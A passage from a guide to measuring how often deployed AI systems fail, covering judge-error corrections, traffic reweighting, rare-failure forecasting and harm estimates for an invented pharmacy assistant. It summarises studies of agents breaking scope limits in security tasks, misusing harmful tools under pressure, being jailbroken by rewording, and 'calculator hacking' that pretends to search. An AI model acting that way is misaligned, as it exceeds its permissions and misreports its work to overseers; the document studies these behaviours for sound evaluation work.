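*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to agents that test websites for security weaknesses. A client sets limits on what the agent may touch, and each of the 30 tasks contains a hidden code that the agent can reach only by breaking those limits. An agent that submits the code must have broken them. For all other runs, a judge built on Claude Sonnet 5 reads the record and decides whether the agent broke the limits.

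To measure the judge's errors, an expert labelled 50 runs that the judge had flagged and 50 that it had passed, without knowing which were which. He or she found 36 violations, all of them among the flagged runs. After weighting, this gave a sensitivity of 100 per cent and a specificity of 90.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 submitted the code in 9.4 per cent of its runs, and the judge flagged 22.7 per cent of the others. The correction reduces that second figure to

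(0.227 + 0.905 − 1) / (1 + 0.905 − 1) = 14.6%

and so raises the share of runs in which the model kept to the limits from 70.0 to 77.4 per cent. The interval for the corrected share runs from 63 to 91 per cent, because each task counts as one cluster and there are only 30 of them.

Caldwell and colleagues present the corrected figures only as a sensitivity analysis, and their data support this caution. For one model, Trinity Large Thinking, the judge flagged 9.3 per cent of the runs that had not submitted the code. That is below the 9.5 per cent expected from false alarms alone, so the formula gives a negative rate, which they set to zero. The correction therefore treats all 16 flagged runs as false alarms. They may have been, but the judge may instead have made fewer mistakes on this model's runs than on the others'.

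The estimated sensitivity of 100 per cent is also uncertain. The expert found no violations among 50 passed runs, but up to about 7 per cent of all passed runs could still contain one. That would mean around 60 missed violations across the 882 passed runs and a sensitivity near 80 per cent.

A different calibration set would have changed the results. On an earlier set of 100 runs, with labels from five people, the same judge had a specificity of only 65.4 per cent, mostly because it flagged runs on which the people disagreed. If Caldwell and colleagues had used that figure, the formula would have set the judge's part of the violation rate to zero for six of the eight models.

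### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses hand labels only to learn about the judge. *Prediction-powered inference* starts from the hand labels themselves and uses the judge to make the estimate more precise. In the version called PPI++,

failure rate = share of hand-labelled answers that are failures + λ × (flagged rate in the unlabelled answers − flagged rate in the hand-labelled answers)

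Suppose the pharmacists label 300 further answers picked at random from the same traffic and find 12 failures, or 4 per cent. The judge flags 5 per cent of these 300 and 6 per cent of the 2,000 unlabelled answers. The labelled sample seems to contain slightly fewer bad answers than usual, so PPI++ adjusts the 4 per cent upwards. The tuning number λ determines by how much. At 0 the method ignores the judge, and at 1 it is the original form of prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the best value for n unlabelled and m labelled answers:

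λ = n/(n + m) × f(1 − f) × J / [p(1 − p)]

With the pharmacy's rates, λ is about 0.44, and the estimate is 4.0 + 0.44 × (6 − 5), or 4.4 per cent. If the judge is useless, J is 0, so λ is also 0 and the estimate uses only the hand labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that, with large samples, PPI++ never gives a larger variance than ignoring the judge.

Both methods can use the same random labels, which makes them easy to compare. The table shows roughly how far each method's 95 per cent interval extends on either side of the estimate, in percentage points. All the figures use the pharmacy's sensitivity, specificity and failure rate, with 2,000 unlabelled answers.

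| Method | 300 random labels | 1,100 random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Hand labels alone | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| PPI++ | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Rogan-Gladen does worst by a wide margin, even though it uses 2,000 extra answers that the hand-label estimate ignores. The pharmacists' finding of 12 failures among 300 random answers is direct evidence about the failure rate, but Rogan-Gladen doesn't use it that way. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, Rogan-Gladen has a higher variance than even the original prediction-powered method for every imperfect judge that does better than chance. PPI++ improves slightly on hand labels. In this example, combining 300 hand labels with the judge's scores gives about the same precision as 425 hand labels alone.

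In simulations with 2,000 answers, Chen and colleagues varied the true rate from 10 to 90 per cent and hand-labelled 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the answers. When the judge was right only 60 per cent of the time on each class, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. They then tested both methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' responses. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, with labels on a tenth of the data. The 90 per cent intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan-Gladen.

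The raw rate did badly in that test, and for some pairs of models its interval never contained the true value. But it is not clear that the judges helped PPI++. A tenth of the data is only 41 to 49 votes, and the textbook formula for a simple percentage gives intervals about 24 to 26 points wide from that many votes without any judges. The guarantee that PPI++ does no harm holds for large samples, so it does not cover a few dozen labels.

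Lee and colleagues compare the Rogan-Gladen estimate with one from a random sample that uses the same number of labels. Even with unlimited judge labels, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is better only if the judge is good and failures are fairly common. For the pharmacy's judge, this condition holds when about 14 to 45 per cent of answers are failures. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close, and GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

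### Labels from a different mix of answers

This comparison counts against Rogan-Gladen, but it assumes that the hand labels are a random sample of the answers in question. The pharmacy's calibration set isn't a random sample, since a third of its answers are failures. If the chain put that set into the original prediction-powered formula, with λ at 1, it would start from a failure rate of 33.3 per cent. The judge flags 76 of the set's 300 answers, or 25.3 per cent, so the formula would give 33.3 + 6 − 25.3, or 14 per cent. With λ at 0.44 the result would be worse, at about 25 per cent.

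Rogan-Gladen gives 4.5 per cent from the same set because it requires only that the judge's error rate on failures be the same in the calibration and test data, and likewise its error rate on acceptable answers. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation in which the true accuracy was 50 per cent in the test data and ranged from 25 to 75 per cent in the calibration data. Their version of the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed close to the true accuracy throughout, while the prediction-powered estimate became less accurate as the difference between the two rates grew.

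Fiedler shows that if λ is set to 1/J, the prediction-powered formula corrects for the different mix and becomes identical to Rogan-Gladen. For the pharmacy, 33.3 + (6 − 25.3)/0.67 again gives 4.5 per cent. However, this raises λ from 0.44 to 1.5, so the formula magnifies random error instead of damping it.

Rogan-Gladen is useful for repeated measurement because the chain can label its calibration set once and use it to correct each new month's flagged rate. If the chain instead relied on a random sample of March's answers, it would need a new sample in April. Reusing the calibration set works only as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

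### Weak judges and too few labels

The correction divides by Youden's J, so a smaller J magnifies any error in the numerator more. The pharmacy's J of 0.67 increases errors by half. The moderation classifier described in the opening section had a J of about 0.23, which would more than quadruple them, and a J of 0.1 would increase them tenfold. If J is so low that its interval includes zero, the formula can return almost any failure rate, including one that rises when the flagged rate falls.

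The extreme case is a judge that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for AI agents that handle transactions, which caught only about a fifth of the known patterns of error and, in one batch, flagged no turns of conversation. The paper warns that someone given only that zero cannot put any limit on the true rate without independent human labels. If the chain knew that its own judge caught 20 per cent of failures in exactly this kind of traffic, then no flags among 2,000 answers would put the failure rate below about 0.75 per cent. But when a judge flags nothing, it is usually because it can't detect a whole kind of failure, and a sensitivity measured on other kinds then doesn't apply. The paper's sensitivity figure has a similar problem, because it counts patterns of error while the flagged rate counts turns.

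Having too few labels causes problems even when the judge is good. The corrected rate falls below zero whenever the flagged rate is smaller than the measured false-alarm rate. For the pharmacy, this happens when the flagged rate is below 3 per cent. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, had this problem when he measured how often language models recommend films and products that don't exist in a catalogue. For films, three of the four corrected rates were negative, so he kept the raw rates as his main result.

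He attributes this to having only three labelled titles from outside the film catalogue, but his published error rates suggest a simpler explanation. They imply that the judge wrongly rejected one of the 40 labelled titles in the catalogue, a false-alarm rate of 2.5 per cent. The raw rates for the four models were 0.6, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.7 per cent, and only the last is above 2.5, so the error on that one title determined which models got an impossible score.

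Setting negative corrected rates to zero hides the problem but doesn't fix it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a judge that compares points made by different reviewers of scientific papers. The judge, GPT-5.4, correctly recognised 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs of points as different, so the correction returns zero whenever the judge labels fewer than 3.2 per cent of pairs similar. Because that cut-off is based on only three errors in 94, its true value could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 9 per cent. The paper includes this uncertainty in its intervals by repeating the whole calculation 10,000 times, each time resampling the reviewed papers and drawing new values for sensitivity and specificity. A deployer can do the same in a few lines of code, without the delta method.

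Shen and colleagues use a more elaborate method, which estimates the failure rate, sensitivity and specificity together and uses the hand labels to keep the last two within plausible ranges. They tested it on responses from Alpaca-7B, an old and fairly unsafe model, with Llama 3.3 70B judging whether each response was unsafe. The average squared error was about 9 per cent lower than with the best existing methods, and over 30 per cent lower when they also grouped responses by the judge's confidence and had few labels. Labelling 330 answers instead of 300 would reduce the error by about the same 9 per cent, so most deployers would do better to label the extra 30.

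### One calibration for several systems

A chain choosing between two assistants will be tempted to calibrate the judge on one and use the results for both. If the judge's error rates differ between the assistants, the corrected rate for the uncalibrated one is off by

[ f × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − f) × (difference in specificity) ] / J

where f is the uncalibrated assistant's true failure rate, each difference is its figure minus the calibrated assistant's, and J comes from the calibrated assistant. Suppose the chain's new assistant fails on only 3 per cent of dose questions, against 4.5 per cent for the old one. It gives longer answers with more warnings, and the judge mistakes a few of these for failures, so specificity drops from 0.97 to 0.95. The judge then flags about 7 per cent of the new assistant's answers. Corrected with the old error rates, that becomes 5.9 per cent,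 and the safer assistant looks more dangerous.

Fiedler, of the job-search company Indeed, studied this problem in simulations and on real data. The simulations compared two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points, using a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity. In one series, he reduced the judge's quality while keeping its J for the two models 0.05 apart. The shared correction's intervals missed the true difference too often even with a moderately good judge, and the correction did worse as J fell. In the other series, he fixed J at 0.3 for one model and raised it for the other. Once the gap reached 0.3, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw scores. PPI++, which needs separate labels for each model, stayed fairly reliable in both series.

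The real data came from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice exam questions, so the test measured knowledge, not safety. Fiedler removed the final answers from the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then had two language models judge it. He used a third of the questions for calibration and took the shared error rates from Qwen alone. Gemma's true accuracy on the biology questions was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the estimated differences in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals. Negative values mean Qwen appears better.

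| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw scores gave the difference in accuracy between Qwen and Gemma the wrong sign. The shared correction made the error two or three times larger, and its intervals still excluded the true difference. Mistral Large accepted 99 per cent of Qwen's correct responses but only 75 per cent of Gemma's. The shared correction applied the 99 per cent rate to both models, so it counted the extra rejections as wrong answers and estimated Gemma's accuracy at 24 per cent when it was really 77 per cent. PPI++ got the sign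 right with the same number of labels, but it exaggerated the difference about threefold.

Some of these apparent errors may be correct judgments, because the judges graded the reasoning while the reference label recorded whether the final answer was right, and a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. The fault would then be in how the score was defined rather than in the judge, but it would still distort a shared correction. The failure rates of 23 and 28 per cent are also much higher than a pharmacy would accept, and both models are small and old. The case shows how badly a shared calibration can go wrong, but it doesn't establish how often that happens.

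Fiedler proposes two diagnostics, J for each system and the difference in J between the systems, both estimated with intervals. Both gave clear warnings in biology, where the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. They gave no such warning in mathematics, where the same judge had moderate J values (0.40 and 0.52) and the interval for the difference included zero. The shared correction still put Qwen 8.9 points ahead there, although the two models were practically equal. Fiedler therefore treats the diagnostics as warning signs, not as proof that a comparison is sound.

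When failures are rare, the difference in J can also miss an error in the shared correction. If the judge's sensitivity is two points higher on the new assistant and its specificity is two points lower, J is the same for both assistants, but the shared correction still gives a failure rate about three points too high. A deployer with rare failures should also compare the two specificities directly.

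### Choosing a method

1. Report the flagged rate in every case, under that name. Without reference labels it is all there is, and it should not be compared with a tolerated failure rate.
2. Estimate J for the system in question, with an interval. If the interval comes close to zero, stop using the judge for this purpose and label a random sample by hand.
3. If people can label a random sample of the answers in question, use PPI++, and work out the estimate from the hand labels alone as a check. When the two intervals are about equally wide, or the sample has only a few dozen labels, report the hand labels.
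4. If the labels come from an older or failure-rich set, use Rogan-Gladen. Before relying on it, label some recent acceptable answers to check the specificity. A corrected rate below zero means that the calibration set is too small or doesn't fit, and more labels are the only good remedy.
5. To compare two systems, label answers from both.

The pharmacy already has a calibration set with many failures, so it uses the Rogan-Gladen correction, adds labels for 800 acceptable answers and reports a failure rate of 4.5 per cent, with an interval of 2.2 to 6.7. At a minute per answer, the extra labels take the pharmacists about 13 hours. If they had started with 300 random answers, they would have had an interval of about the same width after five hours.

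## Adjusting the test result to the deployer's own users

The pharmacy's corrected failure rate of 4.5 per cent comes from questions customers asked on its website. Most safety scores come from prompts written for a test, and a system can fail on those far more or far less often than in real use. Customers ask a different mix of questions, word them differently and have longer conversations. The live product may have tools that the test version lacked, and some users deliberately try to make it fail. Even a deployer with a perfect judge has to estimate how much these differences change the failure rate.

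### Reweighting by type of request

Suppose the pharmacists sort the 2,000 website questions by type. In 1,800 of them the customer asks about a single medicine. In the other 200 the customer is combining medicines, such as a painkiller and a cold remedy. After correction for the judge's errors, the assistant fails on 3 per cent of the routine questions and 18 per cent of the combined ones. That makes 54 + 36 = 90 failures, or 4.5 per cent of the total. (These figures are again invented.)

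An engineer who writes a test set will probably include plenty of hard questions. If half the prompts concerned combined medicines, the same assistant would fail on 10.5 per cent of them. To convert a test result into a rate for real customers, weight each type's failure rate by its share of real traffic:

failure rate in use = Σ (share of traffic × failure rate for that type) = 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 18% = 4.5%

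The weights can reverse a comparison between two versions of the assistant. A new version might fail on 4 per cent of routine questions and 10 per cent of combined ones. Its failure rate would be 7 per cent on the half-and-half test set, clearly better than the old version's 10.5, but 4.6 per cent on the website, slightly worse than before.

The test set can have a different mix of prompt types from the traffic, as long as the engineers record each prompt's type. Including more hard questions makes the estimate for that type more precise. For the pharmacy, a test of 2,000 prompts has the least sampling error with about 1,600 routine and 400 combined questions, if the judge's errors are ignored.

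Reweighting corrects only the mix of question types. It assumes that the test questions within each type resemble the customers' questions, and it can't help with a type that has no test questions. The shares can also change over time. Each extra percentage point of combined-medicine questions adds 0.15 percentage points to the failure rate, so if their share doubled to 20 per cent in the cold season, the rate would rise to 6 per cent with no change in the assistant.

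### Weighting by how often people ask

The opening section's comparison of sexual and violent requests used the same method. Yu and colleagues took the refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, and the frequencies from WildChat. The table gives all four of their categories for Claude 3 Haiku. The figures come from the paper's appendix because a table in the main text swaps the results for sexual content and violence.

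| Category | Requests refused | Requests per 1,000 queries | Estimated harmful responses per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1.4 | 0.07 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 7.9 | 1.2 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 59.3 | 11.5 |

The refusal rates differ by at most 17 percentage points, but the estimates in the last column differ about a thousandfold. These estimates are probably too high, because AIR 2024 counts only clear refusals as refusals, so the remainder includes ambiguous replies.

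The weighting doesn't change how models rank within each category, but it can change their overall ranking. On a plain average of the four categories, Claude 3 Opus refused 85 per cent of requests and the small model Llama 3 8B refused 83 per cent. With the WildChat weights, Opus would give about 20 harmful responses per 1,000 queries and Llama about 14, because Llama refused more of the sexual requests, which are by far the most common. These models date from 2024, so the figures illustrate the method but are weak evidence about current systems. The pharmacy also couldn't use these weights, since its customers presumably ask for erotica less often than WildChat's users and ask about medicines more often.

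### The size of the user base

Yu and colleagues' results show how much the number of users matters. They tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts that cause injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both fell below the "Good" standard in 12.5 per cent of cases, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model.

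The main reason is that Yu and colleagues assigned ChatGPT 59 per cent of the teenagers' conversations and Claude 3 per cent. This gives ChatGPT about 46,200 relevant conversations a month and Claude about 2,300, a twentyfold difference. The burden also depends on the severity of each scenario and how far each response fell short, and by that measure the OpenAI model did about a third better per conversation.

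The factor of 14 therefore matters to a health authority deciding which company to contact first, but not to a parent choosing a chatbot for one teenager. The estimates are rough. Yu and colleagues had to assume how often teenagers seek advice, and their number of conversations for Google's Gemini is nearly twice what its 10 per cent share implies.

### Wording

Zhou and colleagues tested how five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, respond to the same request when it is worded differently. They wrote each of 370 harmful requests in five ways: the standard English version, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question.

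No single rewording was the most dangerous for every model, and the average rate of unsafe answers stayed between 8 and 13 per cent. But between 5 and 13 per cent of the requests got a safe answer in the standard wording and an unsafe one in another. Random variation did not cause these changes. When the researchers sent the requests in the standard wording to two of the models five times, at the setting that minimises randomness, none of the 370 verdicts changed from safe to unsafe.

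The figure a deployer needs depends on how its users behave. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 14.9 per cent of the requests unsafely in the standard wording. Its average over all five wordings was about 10 per cent, which is the better estimate for people who ask once in their own words. But 27.8 per cent of the requests got an unsafe answer in at least one wording, which is closer to what someone would achieve by rephrasing until the model complied.

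These five wordings are not a sample of how people talk. Three of the four rewordings came from the same Chinese translation software, and the models are no longer current. Other work suggests that the problem is not limited to translation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that ordinary rewrites of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The pharmacy should therefore take its wordings from customers' messages, including the misspelt drug names.

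Rewording can also cause needless refusals. When Zhou and colleagues reworded 250 harmless requests in the same ways, the models refused 6 to 18 per cent that they had answered in the original wording. The pharmacy therefore also needs to vary the wording of the requests behind its separate refusal score.

### Tools and longer conversations

An agent's failure rate can depend on details as minor as a tool's name. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes PropensityBench, a test from the data company Scale AI and several collaborators. It gives an agent a task and two tools, a safe one that keeps failing and a harmful one that works, with instructions that state the harmful tool's consequences. When the testers gave the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name, such as "use_synthetic_data" instead of "use_fake_data", OpenAI's o4-mini misused it in 59.3 per cent of cases,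 up from 15.8. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the rate rose from 12.2 to 47.1 per cent.

Pressure, such as deadlines or threatened losses, also raised the average misuse rate across models, from 18.6 to 46.9 per cent. These figures don't predict rates in ordinary use, because the safe tool fails by design and the models are from 2025. But they show that an agent can look several times safer when a dangerous tool is obviously labelled than it would be with the same tool under a bland name. If the pharmacy lets its assistant reorder prescriptions, it should test the assistant with the live system's tool names, error messages and delays.

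The pharmacy's risk model counts conversations, but its judge labels single answers. Its dose conversations nearly always contain one dose answer, so it can use the 4.5 per cent failure rate directly. If they contained three, and failures were independent, about 13 per cent of conversations would include at least one failure. Failures probably cluster, though, because a misunderstanding in the first answer carries over into the next. Labelling a sample of whole conversations is therefore safer than calculating the rate from single answers. OpenAI likewise concluded from incidents with long-running agents that an evaluation is most useful when its tasks match real use in kind and length.

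### Deliberate attack

In WildChat, about 1 per cent of queries (9,845 of 1,039,785) contained well-known jailbreak patterns. A deployer could treat attacks as another type of request. If 1 per cent of the pharmacy's dose questions were attacks and 60 per cent of those succeeded, the overall failure rate would rise from 4.5 to about 5.1 per cent.

That sum is useful for checking whether attacks matter to the total, but the pharmacy should keep attacks in a separate scenario. Someone who tricks the assistant into naming a fatal dose has a different purpose from a customer who wants to know how many tablets to take, and a different chance of coming to harm. Attackers also try again after a refusal, so the relevant rate is the share who eventually succeed. Because they learn from one another, attacks that made up 1 per cent of last year's logs and mostly failed could become more common and more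 successful once somebody posts a method that works.

### Estimating exposure before launch

A deployer that already has traffic can sample it. One that has not launched yet has three main substitutes.

The first is the record of whatever service the system will replace. The pharmacy could have counted how many of 400 past telephone and email enquiries about doses involved combined medicines. If 40 did, the share is 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 7 to 13. With the same failure rates for each type, the overall failure rate is between 4.1 and 5.0 per cent, so this uncertainty is small compared with the judge's errors. A bigger worry is that people may ask a machine about things they would not raise with a pharmacist, such as recreational drugs.

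A pilot gives better evidence because people are using the actual product. The chain could let the assistant draft answers for a few weeks while pharmacists check each one before it goes out. The chain would then see the mix of questions, how customers word them and how long conversations run, without exposing customers to wrong doses. But a pilot in June doesn't measure what customers ask in January, and customers who know that a pharmacist is reading may write differently.

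Public conversation data is the weakest substitute. WildChat's contributors got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. The pharmacy could search it for examples of how people ask about medicines, but should not use it to estimate how often its own customers will ask such questions.

### Replaying real conversations

A deployer that already has traffic can use it to test the next version of its model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). They took a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, removed identifying details and cut each conversation off after a user's message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and a language-model judge checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.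 They used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, which they later measured with the same judge. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the company now uses the method in its safety reviews.

Replaying was good at predicting the direction of large changes. When the real rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it was right 84 per cent of the time. For the types of harmful content that OpenAI's older test also covered, replaying was right in 92 per cent of cases and the older test in 54 per cent. The older test consists of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, so, like the pharmacy's half-and-half test set, it over-represents hard cases.

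The predicted rates were less impressive, mostly falling within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's worked about as well overall, mainly because many rates hardly changed. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

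To find the cause of the forecast errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release and compared the results with its live record. Any gap had to come from the test set-up, since the model and the kind of traffic were the same. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect set-up, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. A deployer can run the same check before testing anything new, by replaying current conversations with the current version and comparing its failure rate with the live one. If the rates differ, the engineers should fix the set-up before they trust a forecast for the next version.

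Tools make replaying harder, because a test agent must not place real orders. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to tell real sessions from imitations picked the imitation as real only 11.6 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would give, when the imitating model could consult the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

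Williams and colleagues also replayed WildChat conversations to see how well outsiders could do without OpenAI's data. The typical error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the replays correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64 per cent of the time, which is better than chance but weak evidence for choosing a supplier. Recent traffic is preferable even for a company with years of logs, because misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's release than between successive models.

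All the researchers work for OpenAI, and their data exclude business customers, API use and conversations with attached files. Their forecasts and outcomes are both rates of failures flagged by a judge, so a judge that missed the same kinds of failure before and after release would make the forecasts look accurate. The pharmacy would therefore still have to correct its replayed results for the judge's errors, and it would need a lawful basis for reusing customers' health questions.

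### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose the judge flags none of the 2,000 answers as recommending a lethal dose. If it catches every such answer, the chance of this result is (1 − f)ⁿ, where f is the true rate and n is the number of answers. That chance falls to 5 per cent when f is about 3/n, so the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the rate is about 0.15 per cent, or 15 of the pharmacy's 10,000 dose conversations each month. If the judge catches only 70 per cent of these answers, the limit rises to about 0.21 per cent. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, even with a judge that misses nothing, the chain would need about 300,000 answers with no such case, which is two and a half years of dose questions.

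The oversampling and weighting that the pharmacists used for their calibration set can also help with rare failures. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea at Pinterest to estimate the share of users' views that go to prohibited content each day. The pharmacy could use a cheap classifier to select conversations that mention large quantities or several medicines, and label only a few of the rest. The estimate becomes fragile if the classifier misses failures, because when each labeled conversation from the rest represents 1,000 conversations, a single failure among them adds 1,000 to the estimated total.

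*Importance sampling* applies the same principle to a model's outputs. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations so that it misbehaves more often, collect its answers and weight each harmful one by

probability of the answer from the real model / probability of the answer from the altered model

A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. On small open models, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's internals, so a deployer that rents a closed model can't use it.

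Angell and colleagues also asked each model the same 313 harmful questions 10,000 times. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once with its most likely words, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of them. Over 10,000 tries, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the questions. Some of that increase may come from the judge's false alarms, which accumulate over many tries.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. They estimate the probability p that each test question produces the bad behaviour. In their model, −log p for the worst question, the one with the highest p, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose p is 1 per cent for the worst of 100 questions and 5 per cent for the worst of 1,000. Then −log p falls from 4.6 to 3.0, a factor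 of 0.65. Multiplying by 0.65 again gives 1.95, or a p of about 14 per cent for the worst of 10,000 questions. Another tenfold increase gives about 28 per cent for the worst of 100,000. In practice, they fit this relationship to the ten highest values of p in the test.

The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all settings the figure was 72 per cent, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. A tenfold error is tolerable for predicting whether a failure will occur at all, but too large for checking a rate against a limit of 2 per cent.

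The pharmacy would have trouble using the method with its current judge, which wrongly flags 3 per cent of acceptable answers. A question that never produces a failure would seem to have a p of about 3 per cent. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by computing the probability of one particular harmful sentence directly from the model. The pharmacy could write a small program that extracts the dose from each answer and compares it with a known fatal amount, which should raise far fewer false alarms than a language model.

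Extrapolation also assumes that future questions come from the same source as the test questions. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when this assumption fails, and Williams and colleagues warn that a new tool could cause failures that no old conversation would trigger. If a failure is so serious that even the upper limit from testing is unacceptable, more testing before launch is unlikely to settle whether the risk is acceptable. The chain would do better to use a fixed rule to block answers that contain fatal doses, and then test the rule on such answers.

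## Estimating the harm that follows a failure

The pharmacy chain now has a number for every factor in its risk model. Customers hold about 10,000 dose conversations a month, and the assistant gives a wrong answer in 4.5 per cent of them, or 450. If 1 wrong answer in 200 injures someone, the expected harm is

10,000 × 0.045 × 1/200 ≈ 2.2 injuries a month

The chain tolerates one a month, so on these figures the assistant is not safe enough. The number of conversations and the failure rate were measured, but the 1 in 200 is an assumption that nobody has checked.

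### The input that matters most

To find out how much that assumption matters, the deployer can vary one factor in the chain at a time and hold the others fixed. The table shows this for the pharmacy's invented figures. The range for the number of conversations assumes that somebody read a random sample of 2,000 conversations and found 100 about doses.

| Factor | Plausible range | Injuries a month |
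|---|---|---|
| Dose conversations a month | 8,300 to 12,100 | 1.9 to 2.7 |
| Failure rate | 2.2% to 6.7% | 1.1 to 3.4 |
| Chance that a failure injures someone | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50 | 0.45 to 9 |

Varying the chance of injury across its range changes the result by a factor of 20, while varying the failure rate changes it by a factor of 3. If all three ranges are independent 95 per cent intervals on a log scale, the combined estimate runs from about 0.3 to 9 injuries a month, and the chance of injury accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the variance. Labelling another thousand answers would therefore hardly narrow the combined range.

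Even the lowest plausible failure rate gives 1.1 injuries a month, so measuring the failure rate more precisely is unlikely to change the verdict, but better evidence about how often wrong answers injure someone could. At a 4.5 per cent failure rate, the assistant is within tolerance if fewer than 1 wrong answer in 450 injures someone, and the chain can investigate whether that is the case.

### Evidence about what happens after a failure

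A wrong answer injures a customer only if she follows it and the dose is large enough to hurt her. If 1 in 5 customers who get a wrong answer follows it, and 1 in 40 of those is injured, then 1 in 200 wrong answers leads to an injury. The chain could estimate the first rate by telephoning customers to ask what they did with the assistant's advice, and the second by looking up the effects of an overdose in medical studies or poison-centre records.

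In their methodology for risk modelling, Murray and colleagues recommend splitting a step until an expert can estimate each part. They warn that narrow parts can miss routes to harm that a broader estimate would cover. The pharmacy's split, for example, leaves out the customer who ignores the advice herself but passes it on to her mother. They advise against splitting a step if data already exist on the overall outcome.

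Incident records sometimes provide such data. Suppose the chain's pharmacists have logged 2,000 wrong doses that staff gave over the telephone, and 8 of them led to injuries. The injury rate is 1 in 250, but with only eight injuries the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1 in 580 to 1 in 130. Over that interval, the assistant would cause between 0.8 and 3.5 injuries a month. This range is much narrower than before, although it still includes the tolerance.

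The log has its own biases. People are more likely to notice a mistake that hurt someone, which makes mistakes look more dangerous than they are. On the other hand, the log misses any injury that neither the customer nor her doctor connected with the telephone call. Customers may also check a machine's advice more or less carefully than a pharmacist's. Records of incidents with AI systems would avoid this problem, but Murray and colleagues consider them too scarce for statistics so far, and reports about old models may not apply to new ones.

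Insurance claims and court records are useful when the harm is a financial loss, because they show actual payments, but they cover only harms for which someone filed a claim or went to court.

### A cost estimate from court records

Yu and colleagues' copyright estimate uses court records for two of its factors. It is for a chatbot platform with 1,000 daily users who each send about ten queries.

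| Factor | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Queries a year | 3.6 million | Assumed size of the platform |
| Share that are relevant attacks | About 1% | Known jailbreak patterns in WildChat |
| Failure rate | 0.6% | GPT-4 Turbo's results on copyright requests in HarmBench |
| Chance that a violation leads to a claim | About 0.2% | 3,944 US federal copyright suits a year, divided by about 2 million takedown notices |
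| Loss per claim | $31,591 | 202 US court awards from 2011 to 2020 |

The platform receives 36,000 attacks a year, which lead on average to 216 violations, 0.43 claims and the yearly cost of about $14,000 given earlier. But if claims arrive independently, the platform would face none in about two years out of three, and in the other years it could owe anything from a few hundred dollars to millions.

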